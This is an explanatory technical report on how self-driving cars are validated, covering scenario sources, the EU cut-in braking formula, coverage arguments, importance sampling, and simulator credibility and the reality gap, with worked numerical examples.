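Driving logs show what happens on the road and how often. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains that engineers search a recording for events and file each one under the logical scenario whose ranges it fits, or create a new scenario if none fits. The recordings can come from cars, drones or roadside sensors. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 1,777 sensors along 157 kilometres of highway that tracks tens of thousands of vehicles, with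 an average error of about 2 metres along the road. For the van, 2 metres is 0.12 seconds of closing time, which is tolerable. But logs are biased towards ordinary driving on the roads where it was recorded, and a roadside sensor cannot show what the car's own camera would have seen at dusk.

Crash records are cheap and contain a much higher concentration of dangerous events. Researchers cited by Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 18 concrete scenarios from written crash descriptions. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that databases differ in which crashes they include and how many go unreported, and that the people involved in fatal crashes are not typical of careful drivers. The records are also biased towards human weaknesses. They include many drunk and sleepy drivers, but almost nothing about conditions, such as light haze, that people handle without noticing but that may cause software to fail. They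 also omit near misses, such as when the driver behind the van brakes in time.

In expert hazard analysis, engineers work through the system's functions and the features of its ODD, asking what could go wrong and which combinations might be dangerous. They can describe events that have never happened, which logs and crash reports do not contain, but they miss any hazard they fail to imagine. Zhou and colleagues add that formal knowledge bases can lag behind new traffic rules and driving habits, and that handwritten rules become unmanageable as the number of parameters grows. Experts may also discard an event too soon because it seems far-fetched. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend keeping every generated scenario in the risk analysis, even those that have to be labeled "implausible".

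Generative models are the newest source of scenarios. Some turn text into tests. Text2Scenario, for example, uses a language model to convert traffic rules and accident reports into OpenSCENARIO files. Others learn from recorded traffic and produce new trajectories, video or lidar data. These models are fast, but one trained on ordinary traffic has few examples of rare events to learn from, and one that searches for crashes may generate unrealistic driver behavior. Zhou and colleagues point out that a scenario can read well and still include physically impossible movements, so generated scenarios need checking before they are used to test a car.

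A sensible catalogue uses all four sources, because one may include an event that another misses. For exposure, though, developers depend on logs, because crash databases leave out uneventful trips, and experts and generative models cannot observe how often vans pull out at dusk.

### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

The European Commission requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to consider three kinds of scenario, which it explains in Annex III of its 2022 regulation. The cut-in can be any of them:

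- Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical events that the car handles in normal operation. The van pulls out 90 metres ahead, and the car eases off and follows it.
- Critical scenarios involve edge cases or weaknesses in the system's operation, and lead to emergency action. They include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras. Here the van pulls out 30 metres ahead and the car has to brake hard.
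- Failure scenarios involve a broken component in the ADS or the vehicle. The front radar dies as the van moves out, and the car continues normally or takes emergency action, depending on whether it is still safe enough.

EU law and ISO 34502 define "critical" differently. Under ISO 34502, even the 90-metre cut-in is critical on a wet road, because the wet surface raises the risk. Under EU law, the same cut-in is nominal as long as normal driving can handle it. It is therefore hard to interpret a manufacturer's figure for critical scenarios passed without knowing which definition the manufacturer used.

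Annex III sets a minimum list of scenarios, and the manufacturer must use those relevant to its ODD. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. At up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The 60 km/h limit excludes the example of the woman in the dark coat, where the car was doing 72 km/h, but the general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions still applies.

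The manufacturer also has to generate scenarios for foreseeable dangers that are not on the list, using both data and expert knowledge, and document its method. It has to supply evidence for the values it chooses. For critical scenarios, those values should not be limited to the range found in existing databases, which helps guard against the bias of logs.

### The cut-in rule on a wet road and on snow

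For cut-ins, the regulation replaces judgement with a formula. It uses time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, at the moment when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The car must avoid a collision if this time is above

TTC = v/(2b) + r + t/2

where v is the closing speed, b the car's maximum deceleration, r the delay before it starts to brake and t the time the brakes take to reach full force. The formula follows from adding up the distance the car gains on the van. It gains v × r before the brakes act. While they build up, they work at half strength on average, which costs about as much as a further delay of t/2. At full braking, the car then gains v²/(2b) before it has slowed to the van's speed. Dividing the total by v gives the formula.

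For cars with belted passengers, the Commission sets b at 6 metres per second squared, r at 0.1 seconds and t at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the required time is 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, which is a gap of 27 metres. The van is 30 metres ahead, which leaves 1.8 seconds, so the car has to avoid it. This duty applies only if the van was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the Commission assumes gentler braking of 2.4 metres per second squared, and the required time rises to 3.63 seconds.

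The car must meet these values "independently of environmental conditions", but the regulation's rules on turning and crossing assume a dry road in proper condition. On a moderately slippery wet road that limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, the formula gives 1.92 seconds, or 32 metres. A car that waits until the van is in its lane would then hit it at a closing speed of about 16 km/h. The car could avoid the collision by predicting the van's move and braking when it begins to drift across, up to 0.72 seconds earlier.

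It cannot compensate for snow. If the car can brake at only about 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4.4 seconds (16.7/4 + 0.25), or a gap of 74 metres, to avoid a collision. A van that cuts in at the legal threshold of 27 metres leaves about a third of that gap, and the car hits the van at a closing speed of 49 km/h. Even if the car brakes at the start of those 0.72 seconds, it has less than 2.4 of the 4.4 seconds it needs.

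Slowing down helps less than one might expect. With the van at 40 km/h and a gap of 27 metres, a car on snow can avoid the collision if it drives at no more than about 76 km/h instead of 100. But the rule's threshold also falls as the closing speed falls, so at 76 km/h the car would have to avoid a van only 11 metres ahead, which it could not do on snow. A car that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared cannot satisfy the rule by braking alone unless it drives no faster than the queue beside it.

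The manufacturer could instead exclude snow from the ODD, and the regulation gives "no snow" as an example of a condition for the operating manual. But excluding only snowfall would not be enough, because snow can lie on a road for days after it stops falling. To match the formula, the ODD would have to exclude every surface on which the car cannot brake at 6 metres per second squared. Braking that hard takes a friction coefficient of about 0.6, so the exclusion would also cover ice and some wet roads. The car would have to recognise such a surface before it needed to brake hard, although the regulation's list of conditions that the car must recognise includes falling rain and snow but not the grip of the road.

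A manufacturer may also depart from the listed parameters if it documents its assumptions, shows that the risk is not unreasonable and supports this with data from vehicles in service. For example, an operator in a snowy city could propose a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, together with a low speed limit and extra caution beside queues. It is unclear whether an approval authority should accept this, given the wording about environmental conditions, and Ciuffo and colleagues offer no guidance on that part of the annex.

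When the European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, it kept the formula but exempted automated valet parking from it. A car that parks itself must avoid every collision with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. It may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a maximum speed that suits the car park. At 10 km/h, with the same delays, a car on snow stops in under 3 metres.

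## What coverage means, and when a coverage argument holds

The EU's cut-in formula defines which cut-ins a car must handle without crashing, but not how many a manufacturer should test or what else to test. Developers usually justify their choice of tests by coverage, the share of the relevant conditions or scenarios that the tests include. The same tests can give very different coverage figures, depending on what the developer counts.

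### Four things to count

| Coverage of | What the developer counts | What a score of 100% still allows |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | Single values, such as "rain" or "unlit road", that appear in at least one test | No test has rain on an unlit road |
| Parameter combinations | Sets of two, three or more values that appear together | The car fails at a value between the chosen ones |
| Scenario classes | Kinds of event seen in traffic, such as a cut-in | Each class has had one easy test |
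| Exposure-weighted risk | Classes, weighted by how often they occur and how often the car fails in them | The weights are wrong |

Suppose a catalogue has 100 scenario classes and the developer has tested all but one, a pedestrian crossing an unlit road in the rain. Coverage by class is 99%. If one encounter in 100,000 belongs to the missing class, coverage weighted by exposure alone is 99.999%. But if the car handles the other 99 classes well and this one badly, most of the remaining risk comes from the untested class.

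Only the last measure is very informative about safety, and a developer cannot calculate it from a list of tests alone, because it also requires failure probabilities. Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage by the other measures leaves the probability of a crash unknown. Full coverage by those measures is therefore not a principled reason to stop testing.

### Combinations and what pairwise testing misses

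If an ODD has 12 attributes, such as light, rain, road surface and pedestrian clothing, and each can take five values, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. At 30 seconds a test, 1,000 simulators running in parallel would need 85 days to try each combination once, which is expensive but possible. With ten values for each attribute, there would be a trillion combinations, and the same simulators would need about 950 years.

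Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in at least one test. The 12 attributes form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,650 value pairs. Each test includes 66 of them, and a well-chosen set of 45 tests includes them all. If rain on an unlit road is enough to make the car fail every time, the car will fail at least one of the 45 tests.

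If the failure also requires a dark coat, the tests may well miss it. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, and 45 tests can include at most 36% of them, or 7% for four attributes. Testing every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests, and every combination of four takes at least 625, which is practical in a simulator but a lot of work on a track. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, developers mostly make coverage arguments for one factor at a time, or for two or three together.

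Pairwise testing can also miss an intermittent failure. If the car hits the pedestrian once in 100 runs of the same combination, a single run will probably show no collision.

A developer who tests at 2 and 5 millimetres of rain an hour also has to assume that nothing unexpected happens at 3. Zhao and colleagues call such divisions of a continuous range arbitrary, and Betschinske and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a finer grid of test values leaves smaller gaps but requires more tests. The gaps matter less if the car's behaviour changes smoothly from one grid point to the next.

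An autopilot that passes a test with a tight gap can still fail with a more generous one. Li and colleagues found this in five of the eight open autopilots they tested in simulated merges, lane changes and intersections, where they varied the distances to an approaching vehicle and to a stopped one ahead. It happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases, depending on the autopilot and the manoeuvre. All four "end-to-end" autopilots, in which learned software does the whole job of driving, had the problem, but only one of the four built from separate modules did.

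Li and colleagues also checked whether a successful stop from one speed guarantees a stop from the lower speeds the car passes through while braking. For seven of the autopilots it did not. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from a steady 27.5 metres per second than from the moment it passed through that speed while braking from 30. Part of the difference may be the normal delay before the brakes take effect, since 26 metres is less than a second of travel at that speed. Even so, a test from 30 metres per second does not cover a start at 27.5. A commercial fleet's software may be more consistent than these open programs, but its developer would have to demonstrate that before using one test to cover a whole range of speeds.

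### Measuring which classes the tests include

Coverage by class starts from what happens in traffic rather than from a grid. Recognising the classes in thousands of hours of recordings is difficult, but two recent tools do it automatically.

Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each traffic scene into a graph whose nodes are road users and whose links record who is following, beside or facing whom. A program then searches the graph for 18 smaller patterns, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at an intersection. They compared 17,000 real scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes they generated in the CARLA simulator. A cut-out at an intersection, in which a vehicle leaves the lane and exposes another one ahead, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was too common in the simulator, appearing in 42.3% of the simulated scenes and 31.8% of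 the real ones.

A developer who counted only simulated miles would have missed that shortage. The comparison also revealed gaps within classes, such as too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. But the graphs describe only the arrangement and movement of traffic, so a scene in fog has the same graph as one in sunshine unless someone adds the weather.

In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the cost of labelling. Their tool is designed to detect 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, taken from a large American study of human drivers. They had 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of self-driving vehicles and labels for 10,000 of them, mostly from an automated annotator designed by experts. They trained a large vision-language model on these labels, used it to label the other 80,000 scenes, and then trained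 a much smaller model to imitate it.

The small model takes 7.3 seconds per scene, against 69.4 for the large one and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. It is slightly less accurate, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false labels) of 0.80 against 0.84. It is accurate enough to show that a fleet has hardly ever encountered a certain kind of conflict, but less suitable for counting rare events, because it misses 28% of the conflicts in which a vehicle turns across or into another's path. It also works from data that the car's perception software has already processed, so if that software fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark, the conflict may be missing from the coverage record too.

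Both tools show which events a set of tests or recordings contains. Neither shows how likely the car is to fail in them.

### From coverage to a claim about risk

To get from tested classes to a level of risk, a developer multiplies and adds. If the car meets class i on average eᵢ times an hour, and each encounter has a probability pᵢ of ending in a death, the total rate of fatal events is

R = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ

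Zhao and colleagues give a version of this sum for the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario. In a method that Betschinske and colleagues attribute to de Gelder, the developer identifies the classes in the ODD, estimates how often each occurs per hour, simulates the car's response and adds up the expected harm. The result is only as good as five premises:

1. The classes are complete, so every dangerous event belongs to one of them.
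2. The developer knows the exposure to each class.
3. The tests within a class represent the encounters that the car will have on the road.
4. The simulator gives the result that the road would give.
5. The testers recognise every failure.

Suppose the car meets a pedestrian crossing an unlit road in the rain once in 10,000 hours. The developer allows encounters of this kind to cause 10⁻⁸ fatal events per hour, a tenth of the EU's indicative total of 10⁻⁷. The probability of a death in each encounter must then be below 10⁻⁸/10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/10⁻⁴, or 30,000, representative tests without a failure, by the same reasoning as for clean mileage.

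On the road, 30,000 such encounters would take 300 million hours of driving, or 342 years for 100 cars driving continuously. Scenario testing still needs as many encounters, but it skips the uneventful driving between them.

The developer could run fewer tests by counting collisions instead of deaths. If 1 in 100 collisions in this class were fatal, a collision probability of 1% would be acceptable, and 300 tests without a collision would be enough. Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 allows this kind of decomposition. But the developer then needs evidence for the 1-in-100 fatality rate, which would be far too low for pedestrians hit at 20 metres per second.

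The number of tests also depends on how the developer divides up the risk. If the developer allots 10⁻⁸ to each of ten classes and makes each claim with 95% confidence, confidence in all ten claims together could be as low as 50%, because the permitted chances of error add up. For 95% overall, each class needs 99.5%, or about 53,000 tests. Narrower classes require even more tests in total. If the developer splits the rainy crossing into 100 equally frequent subclasses and gives each a hundredth of the allotment, the limit on the failure probability stays at 10⁻⁴. A separate claim for each subclass at 95% confidence then takes 30,000 tests, and the total rises to 3 million.

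### When the premises fail

If the catalogue omits a class of event, the sum leaves out its risk. An unlisted kind of event that occurs once in 100,000 hours and kills someone in 1% of cases adds 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which equals the EU's indicative figure for all driving. The 18 patterns of Mühlenstädt and Bause covered 62% of the road users in their scenes, and the other 38% fitted none of them. They could add more patterns, but someone would still have to show that the longer list was complete. Good and Turing's method uses the number of classes seen only once to estimate what share of events belongs to unseen classes, but it works only for classes that the data could contain. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even unlimited data may not complete a catalogue if the collection method is inadequate. For instance, a fleet that records only by day will never supply the night-time classes.

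Exposure is easier to measure, except for rare classes. Suppose the estimate of one encounter in 10,000 hours comes from five encounters in 50,000 hours of logs. With so few encounters, the true frequency could plausibly be as high as one in 4,800 hours (the upper 95% limit). The developer would then need about 63,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. More tests can make up for an error of this size but not for a missing class.

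Exposure also depends on where and when the service runs, and on the car itself. Betschinske and colleagues note that an automated system may influence which situations it gets into. For example, a car that avoids unlit roads will meet fewer pedestrians on them. A software update that changes how the car chooses routes can therefore invalidate the exposure figure, even if the car responds to pedestrians as it did before.

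Unrepresentative tests are harder to notice. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 5% of the encounters in the class, and the car kills 1% of the pedestrians it encounters in heavy rain but none in lighter rain. The true probability of a death per encounter is 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit. A representative set of 30,000 tests would include about 15 deaths. If the testers used only light and moderate rain, none of the 30,000 tests would include a death, and the coverage report would still show the class as tested.

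Testers cannot safely replace sampling by staging only the worst cases. A car that survives those can still fail in easier ones, as some autopilots did with the more generous gaps.

Li and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a careless car can pass easy tests by luck. In their example, two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 metres, the car under test will get through without checking for the other car. Li and colleagues therefore consider crash counts per mile superficial and want every test to force a reaction. That is right for judging whether the car can merge, but a failure rate has to include the lucky encounters in their natural proportion, because luck also protects people on real roads. The measured rate would be too high if every test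 forced a reaction and too low if most tests had wide gaps.

An inaccurate simulator can undermine a coverage argument. If simulated rain degrades the sensors less than real rain does, a car that often misses pedestrians on real wet nights may pass 30,000 simulated crossings.

Finally, the testers have to recognise a failure when it happens. If an automatic check detects only half of the failures, the developer needs 60,000 clean tests. If it cannot detect a certain kind of failure at all, running more tests will not reveal it. For example, a check that records only collisions will pass a run in which the car never brakes and the pedestrian jumps clear. Li and colleagues note that some test methods define safety as the absence of collisions while others also count traffic violations, so the same run can pass under one method and fail under another. A collision check would also pass a car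 that is too cautious, as Apollo was in 12.7% of the merging tests, where it waited when it could safely have gone.

### Searching for failures

Developers can use an algorithm to search for faults instead of waiting for a representative sample to reveal them. In the simplest version, an optimiser runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to hitting a pedestrian, and changes the pedestrian's speed or starting point to bring the next run closer to a collision.

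Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are also likely. The algorithm chooses a small disturbance at each step of the simulation, such as a hesitation by the pedestrian or a missed radar return. It receives a reward if the run ends in a collision and a penalty for every improbable disturbance. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of each disturbance's probability, the penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The best-scoring run is then the most probable path to a collision that the algorithm has found. In that run, the car might hit a pedestrian who pauses for half a second just as detection briefly drops out, a failure engineers can study and fix.

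None of this gives a failure rate. If 200 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the 20% measures how good the algorithm is at finding collisions, because it chose each run based on earlier results. Even the exact probability of the worst path would not help much, because there may be one such path or millions. A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive, because the algorithm may have searched in the wrong place.

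Li and colleagues add that many search methods create situations that no car could handle, such as another vehicle cutting across the road when the car has no room to brake. They call the result a false rejection. A developer should set those runs aside when judging the software, but they still belong in an estimate of how often people will be hurt.

Finding faults does make a car safer once engineers fix them, though not always more efficiently than random sampling does. Zhao and colleagues compared the two in a simple model in which the car has one fault and engineers repair it perfectly if any test exposes it. Suppose the fault appears in 1% of the encounters in one of 100 classes, and the developer has 10,000 tests:

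| Share of all encounters in the faulty class | Chance of finding the fault with random sampling | Chance with 100 tests for every class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Testing every class equally is much better at finding the fault in the rare class but worse at finding the one in the common class. The fault in the common class causes 2,000 times as many failures, so missing it is far more serious. A developer who tests every class equally should therefore also test on a random sample of ordinary traffic.

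Searches that use language models show a similar trade-off. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had language models on a laptop propose obstacle layouts for a simulated sorting robot, criticise them, and revise them based on the results. They compared 512 of these layouts with two random sets of the same size, running each layout 50 times. The language models' layouts caused more failures and collisions but were less varied. They generally used the maximum number of obstacles and often placed them along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using random layouts for breadth and language models to add difficult cases. A sorting robot is much simpler than a car in traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how many faults the method would find on a road.

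### Importance sampling

A developer can oversample dangerous encounters and still estimate a failure rate, provided that the extra sampling follows known probabilities. The technique is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests. F(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it passes. After n tests, the estimated probability of failure is

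(1/n) × [F(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + F(xₙ)p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

The ratio p/q corrects for the oversampling. If a scenario is ten times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure in it counts as a tenth of a failure.

In the rainy crossing, heavy rain accounts for 5% of encounters. Suppose the developer raises it to 50% and runs 10,000 tests. About 5,000 are in heavy rain and, at a failure probability of 1%, produce 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.1/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, which matches the true rate of 5% × 1%. Random sampling would need 100,000 tests, ten times as many, to produce 50 failures.

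It is fast because the developer guessed correctly that heavy rain was the problem. The other 5,000 tests produced no failures, but they cannot rule out a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴ in lighter rain, which would more than double the total. If q is zero for some scenario in which the car can fail, the estimate omits that failure.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), an early application of importance sampling to self-driving cars, used recordings of human drivers to model how other vehicles change lanes in front of an automated one. Estimating the automated car's crash rate took 47 million miles of simulated natural driving, but only about 4,000 miles with importance sampling. For less serious conflicts, which are more common, the distance fell by a smaller factor, from 45,300 miles to 16.

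A lane change has only a few parameters. In longer traffic scenes, many vehicles make a decision at every moment, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the decisions. If each of 1,000 decisions were 1% more likely in the tests than in real traffic, a run containing them all would have a weight of about 1/21,000. In practice the weights vary widely, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

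In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by letting the surrounding vehicles drive naturally until a critical moment, when a neural network may raise the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, normally works poorly here because almost every moment is uneventful. The "dense" version discards the uneventful moments and trains the network on the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives a driver running a red light as an example of a moment that is kept.

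The team tested the method in simulation and with a real car running the Autoware software. The car drove on highway and urban test tracks while augmented reality supplied the surrounding traffic. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as with natural traffic. This was a large advance in estimating how often a car crashes because of what other drivers do, but the speed-up does not apply to unlit roads or dirty lenses unless someone adds them to the model with realistic probabilities.

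Developers usually prepare the dangerous traffic with a stand-in for the car's software, so the tests become less efficient if the real software has different weaknesses. Later work has concentrated on this problem. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends dense reinforcement learning to generate test traffic that adapts to the car. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), Yang, Xu and colleagues, including Feng, start with a model that predicts which situations will cause a failure and retrain it on the results during testing.

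Yang and colleagues draw a fixed share of tests, such as 5%, from the natural distribution, regardless of the model's predictions. With enough tests, this reaches failures the model does not predict. With a 5% share, every scenario would also be at least a twentieth as common in the tests as in reality, so importance sampling would never count one failure as more than 20. In one of their three trials, a score for how well the model identified failures rose from 0.12 to 0.59 over 150,000 tests. In the other two, it stayed below 0.3. All three trials used simple game-like simulations rather than cars.

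The same correction could in principle shorten road testing. A developer would send cars along unusually difficult routes and give each failure less weight. This would require knowing how common each combination of road, weather and traffic is, both on the chosen routes and in the intended service. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had tested cars this way, and they doubt that anyone can yet model so many variables. For now, importance sampling depends on simulated traffic, even when the car is real.

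## When a simulated result can be believed

A developer who runs 30,000 simulated rainy-night crossings learns about the car only if the simulator gives much the same results as the road would. Researchers call the difference between the two the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of it and describes two ways it can spoil a test. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the developer gets false confidence, because the car passes tests it would fail on the road. If it is harder, or simply wrong, the developer gets false alarms, and engineers work on faults the car does not have.

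### What each kind of simulation exercises

| Kind | What it exercises | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Perception on real recorded data, and the planner's choice at each recorded moment | Nobody would have reacted to a different choice |
| Closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic | Prediction, planning and control over a whole encounter | Simulated people behave like real ones; perception works, if the simulator supplies a perfect list of objects |
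| Sensor simulation | Perception, and the later steps too if they are connected | Artificial camera, lidar and radar data affect the software as real data would |
| Hardware-in-the-loop testing | The car's own computer or controller, with its real timing and connections | The signals fed into it are realistic, and the parts that are not on the bench work |
| Learned world model | Potentially all the driving software, from sensor data to steering commands | The model has learned what the world looks like and how it responds |

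These kinds overlap, since a developer can feed simulated camera images into the car's real computer. The European Commission also defines vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real car drives on a track or test bed in a partly virtual environment. Feng and colleagues used this method in their augmented-reality tests, which put a car with real brakes and tyres in simulated traffic.

The name of a test method does not show which parts of the test are real. Lambertenghi and colleagues classify 235 studies by six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, its steering and brakes, and its computer. In 105 of the studies, researchers left out the position estimate, and in 99 they left out steering, braking and vehicle motion.

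A simulated result can mislead if the test assumes perfect perception. Suppose a woman in a dark coat is in the car's path at night. If the simulator gives the planning software her exact position from 60 metres away, the car will brake and pass the test, but the test won't have checked whether the car could detect her in the dark, which is the hard part. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept this within the programme's procedures but point out that a pass does not establish that perception is robust.

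### Why a replayed log misleads

Suppose a car drove along an unlit road at 20 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it. A woman at the kerb saw that the front car was not slowing, so she waited. The developer then replays the log with new software that detects her earlier and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared.

In the replay, the new software brakes the car, but the driver behind keeps going at 20 metres per second, as recorded. With a gap of 20 metres and braking at 2 metres per second squared, he hits the car after √(2 × 20/2) = 4.5 seconds, at a closing speed of 9 metres per second. A real driver would almost certainly have slowed down, so the collision is a false alarm. The recorded woman stays at the kerb, though a real woman might have taken the slowing car as an invitation and stepped out. The replay doesn't test whether the new software would stop for her,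 so it may give the developer false confidence.

If the developer replays raw camera footage, the view is also wrong, because the footage shows the road from the recorded car's position while the new software's car falls behind it. The gap is 0.25 metres after half a second, 4 metres after two seconds and 20 metres after 4.5 seconds. Log replay is therefore a good way to check whether new software detects the woman in real darkness and rain, but it doesn't reliably show how the encounter would end.

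In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. NVIDIA's *How to Post-Train Autonomous Vehicle Models in Closed Loop* explains that small errors in prediction or planning can add up over time, so a closed loop can reveal failures that tests on fixed data may miss. The European Commission's definition of closed-loop simulation requires simulated objects to respond to the system, while Lambertenghi and colleagues require only that the car's actions affect its own motion and what it observes afterwards.

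*Lao Siji* (2026) describes driving software entered in a competition on AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator. AlpaSim redraws the camera view as the car leaves its recorded path, but in that competition the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the car brakes, the driver behind does not respond and would still hit it. Readers of a "closed-loop" score should therefore check whether the traffic could react.

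Reactive traffic removes this problem but requires a model of how people behave. Developers write rules for simulated drivers, fit the drivers' behavior to observed traffic, or train them on logs. If the simulated drivers are more patient or alert than real ones, the test results again create false confidence.

### Credibility assessment in EU law

A manufacturer cannot get EU approval for a driverless vehicle on simulation alone. The authority must also conduct or witness track and road tests. For the simulations that a manufacturer does use as evidence, the European Commission sets out a credibility assessment in Part 4 of Annex III of its 2022 regulation, which the European Commission left unchanged in its March 2026 amendment. Put in working order, the steps are roughly these:

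1. The manufacturer defines the scope. It states what the simulator is for, which assumptions and limitations it has, and how accurate it needs to be. "Estimating how far away the car detects an adult in up to 10 millimetres of rain an hour" would be a usable scope, while "testing the car in rain" would not. Tools whose errors could endanger people need a full assessment, and others may not.
2. It controls versions and shows that its staff are competent. It must store every version that produced evidence and be able to trace each result to one of them. If it relies on another company's tools or data, it has to explain why it trusts them.
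3. It documents the input data, meaning the measurements it used to calibrate and validate the models. This includes their quality, such as sensor noise, and whether they cover the functions it wants to simulate.
4. It verifies the simulator by checking the code, estimating numerical errors and varying the inputs. The last of these shows which inputs matter most and whether any combination makes the simulator behave unrealistically.
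5. It validates the simulator against the real world. It compares quantities such as detection rate, speed or the moment of braking, using accuracy thresholds that it has defined beforehand. It can do this for the sensor model alone, the vehicle model alone or the whole system.
6. It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the model's parameters and the model's structure, and works out how much these could change the result. If necessary, it adds a safety margin.

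The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority reviews the handbook and may run physical tests of its own. The outcome is an envelope, or set of conditions, within which the manufacturer may use the simulator's results as evidence.

The last two steps can reverse a result. Suppose the simulated car detects the woman from 60 metres, and it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Track tests with a dummy show that the simulator overestimates detection distance by 4 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The developer should expect detection at 56 metres on average, and at more than 51 metres in 95% of runs. The car still seems to have a metre to spare. But if the wet road might allow braking at only 4.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car could need 54.4 metres, and the simulated pass is weak evidence that it would stop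 in time. The developer could measure the road's grip more precisely or reduce the speed to 19 metres per second, from which the car stops in 49.6 metres even with the weaker braking.

A 95% margin is also far too small for rare failures. To be sure of detecting the woman in all but one of 10,000 encounters, the developer would have to subtract 3.7 standard deviations instead of 1.6. That reduces the reliable detection distance to 45 metres. This distance is correct only if the errors still follow a bell curve that far from the average, which a few dozen track tests could not show.

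The regulation doesn't specify how accurate a simulator must be, so the manufacturer proposes a tolerance and justifies it. This is reasonable, since an error of 2 metres may be harmless in one test and decisive in another, but it leaves a lot to the authority's technical judgement. The regulation is more demanding about extrapolation. The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. Physics gives some grounds for expecting this in ordinary braking, but it is hard to see what evidence would be sufficient for a rare combination of rain, darkness and clothing.

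### What the UN rules of 2026 add

UN rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Test tracks can be unrealistic too, as the experiments with artificial rain below show. *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, also requires validation to combine virtual, track and real-world testing, so that the results of each can be checked against the others.

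UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would require a manufacturer to document the purpose of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, much as the EU does. UNECE's regulation on driver assistance already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, so neither idea is entirely new to the UN.

How a simulation's input data, accuracy and uncertainty should be assessed depends largely on guidance that is not yet final. GRVA's draft is meant to explain the requirements with examples, and it includes frameworks for simulation credibility. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that GRVA sent a revised version to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

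Numerical thresholds seem unlikely. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The UN is also working more widely to introduce virtual testing into vehicle regulation. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a summary of a workshop held in May, lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the subjects that still need agreement, and these three determine whether a close result counts as a pass.

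### How artificial rain differs from real rain

Developers often check simulated rain against artificial rain on a track, because they can repeat it. But the artificial rain may not be what its label suggests. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements by the ROADVIEW project at two European test facilities:

| Facility | Rain setting (mm per hour) | Average measured (mm per hour) |
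|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
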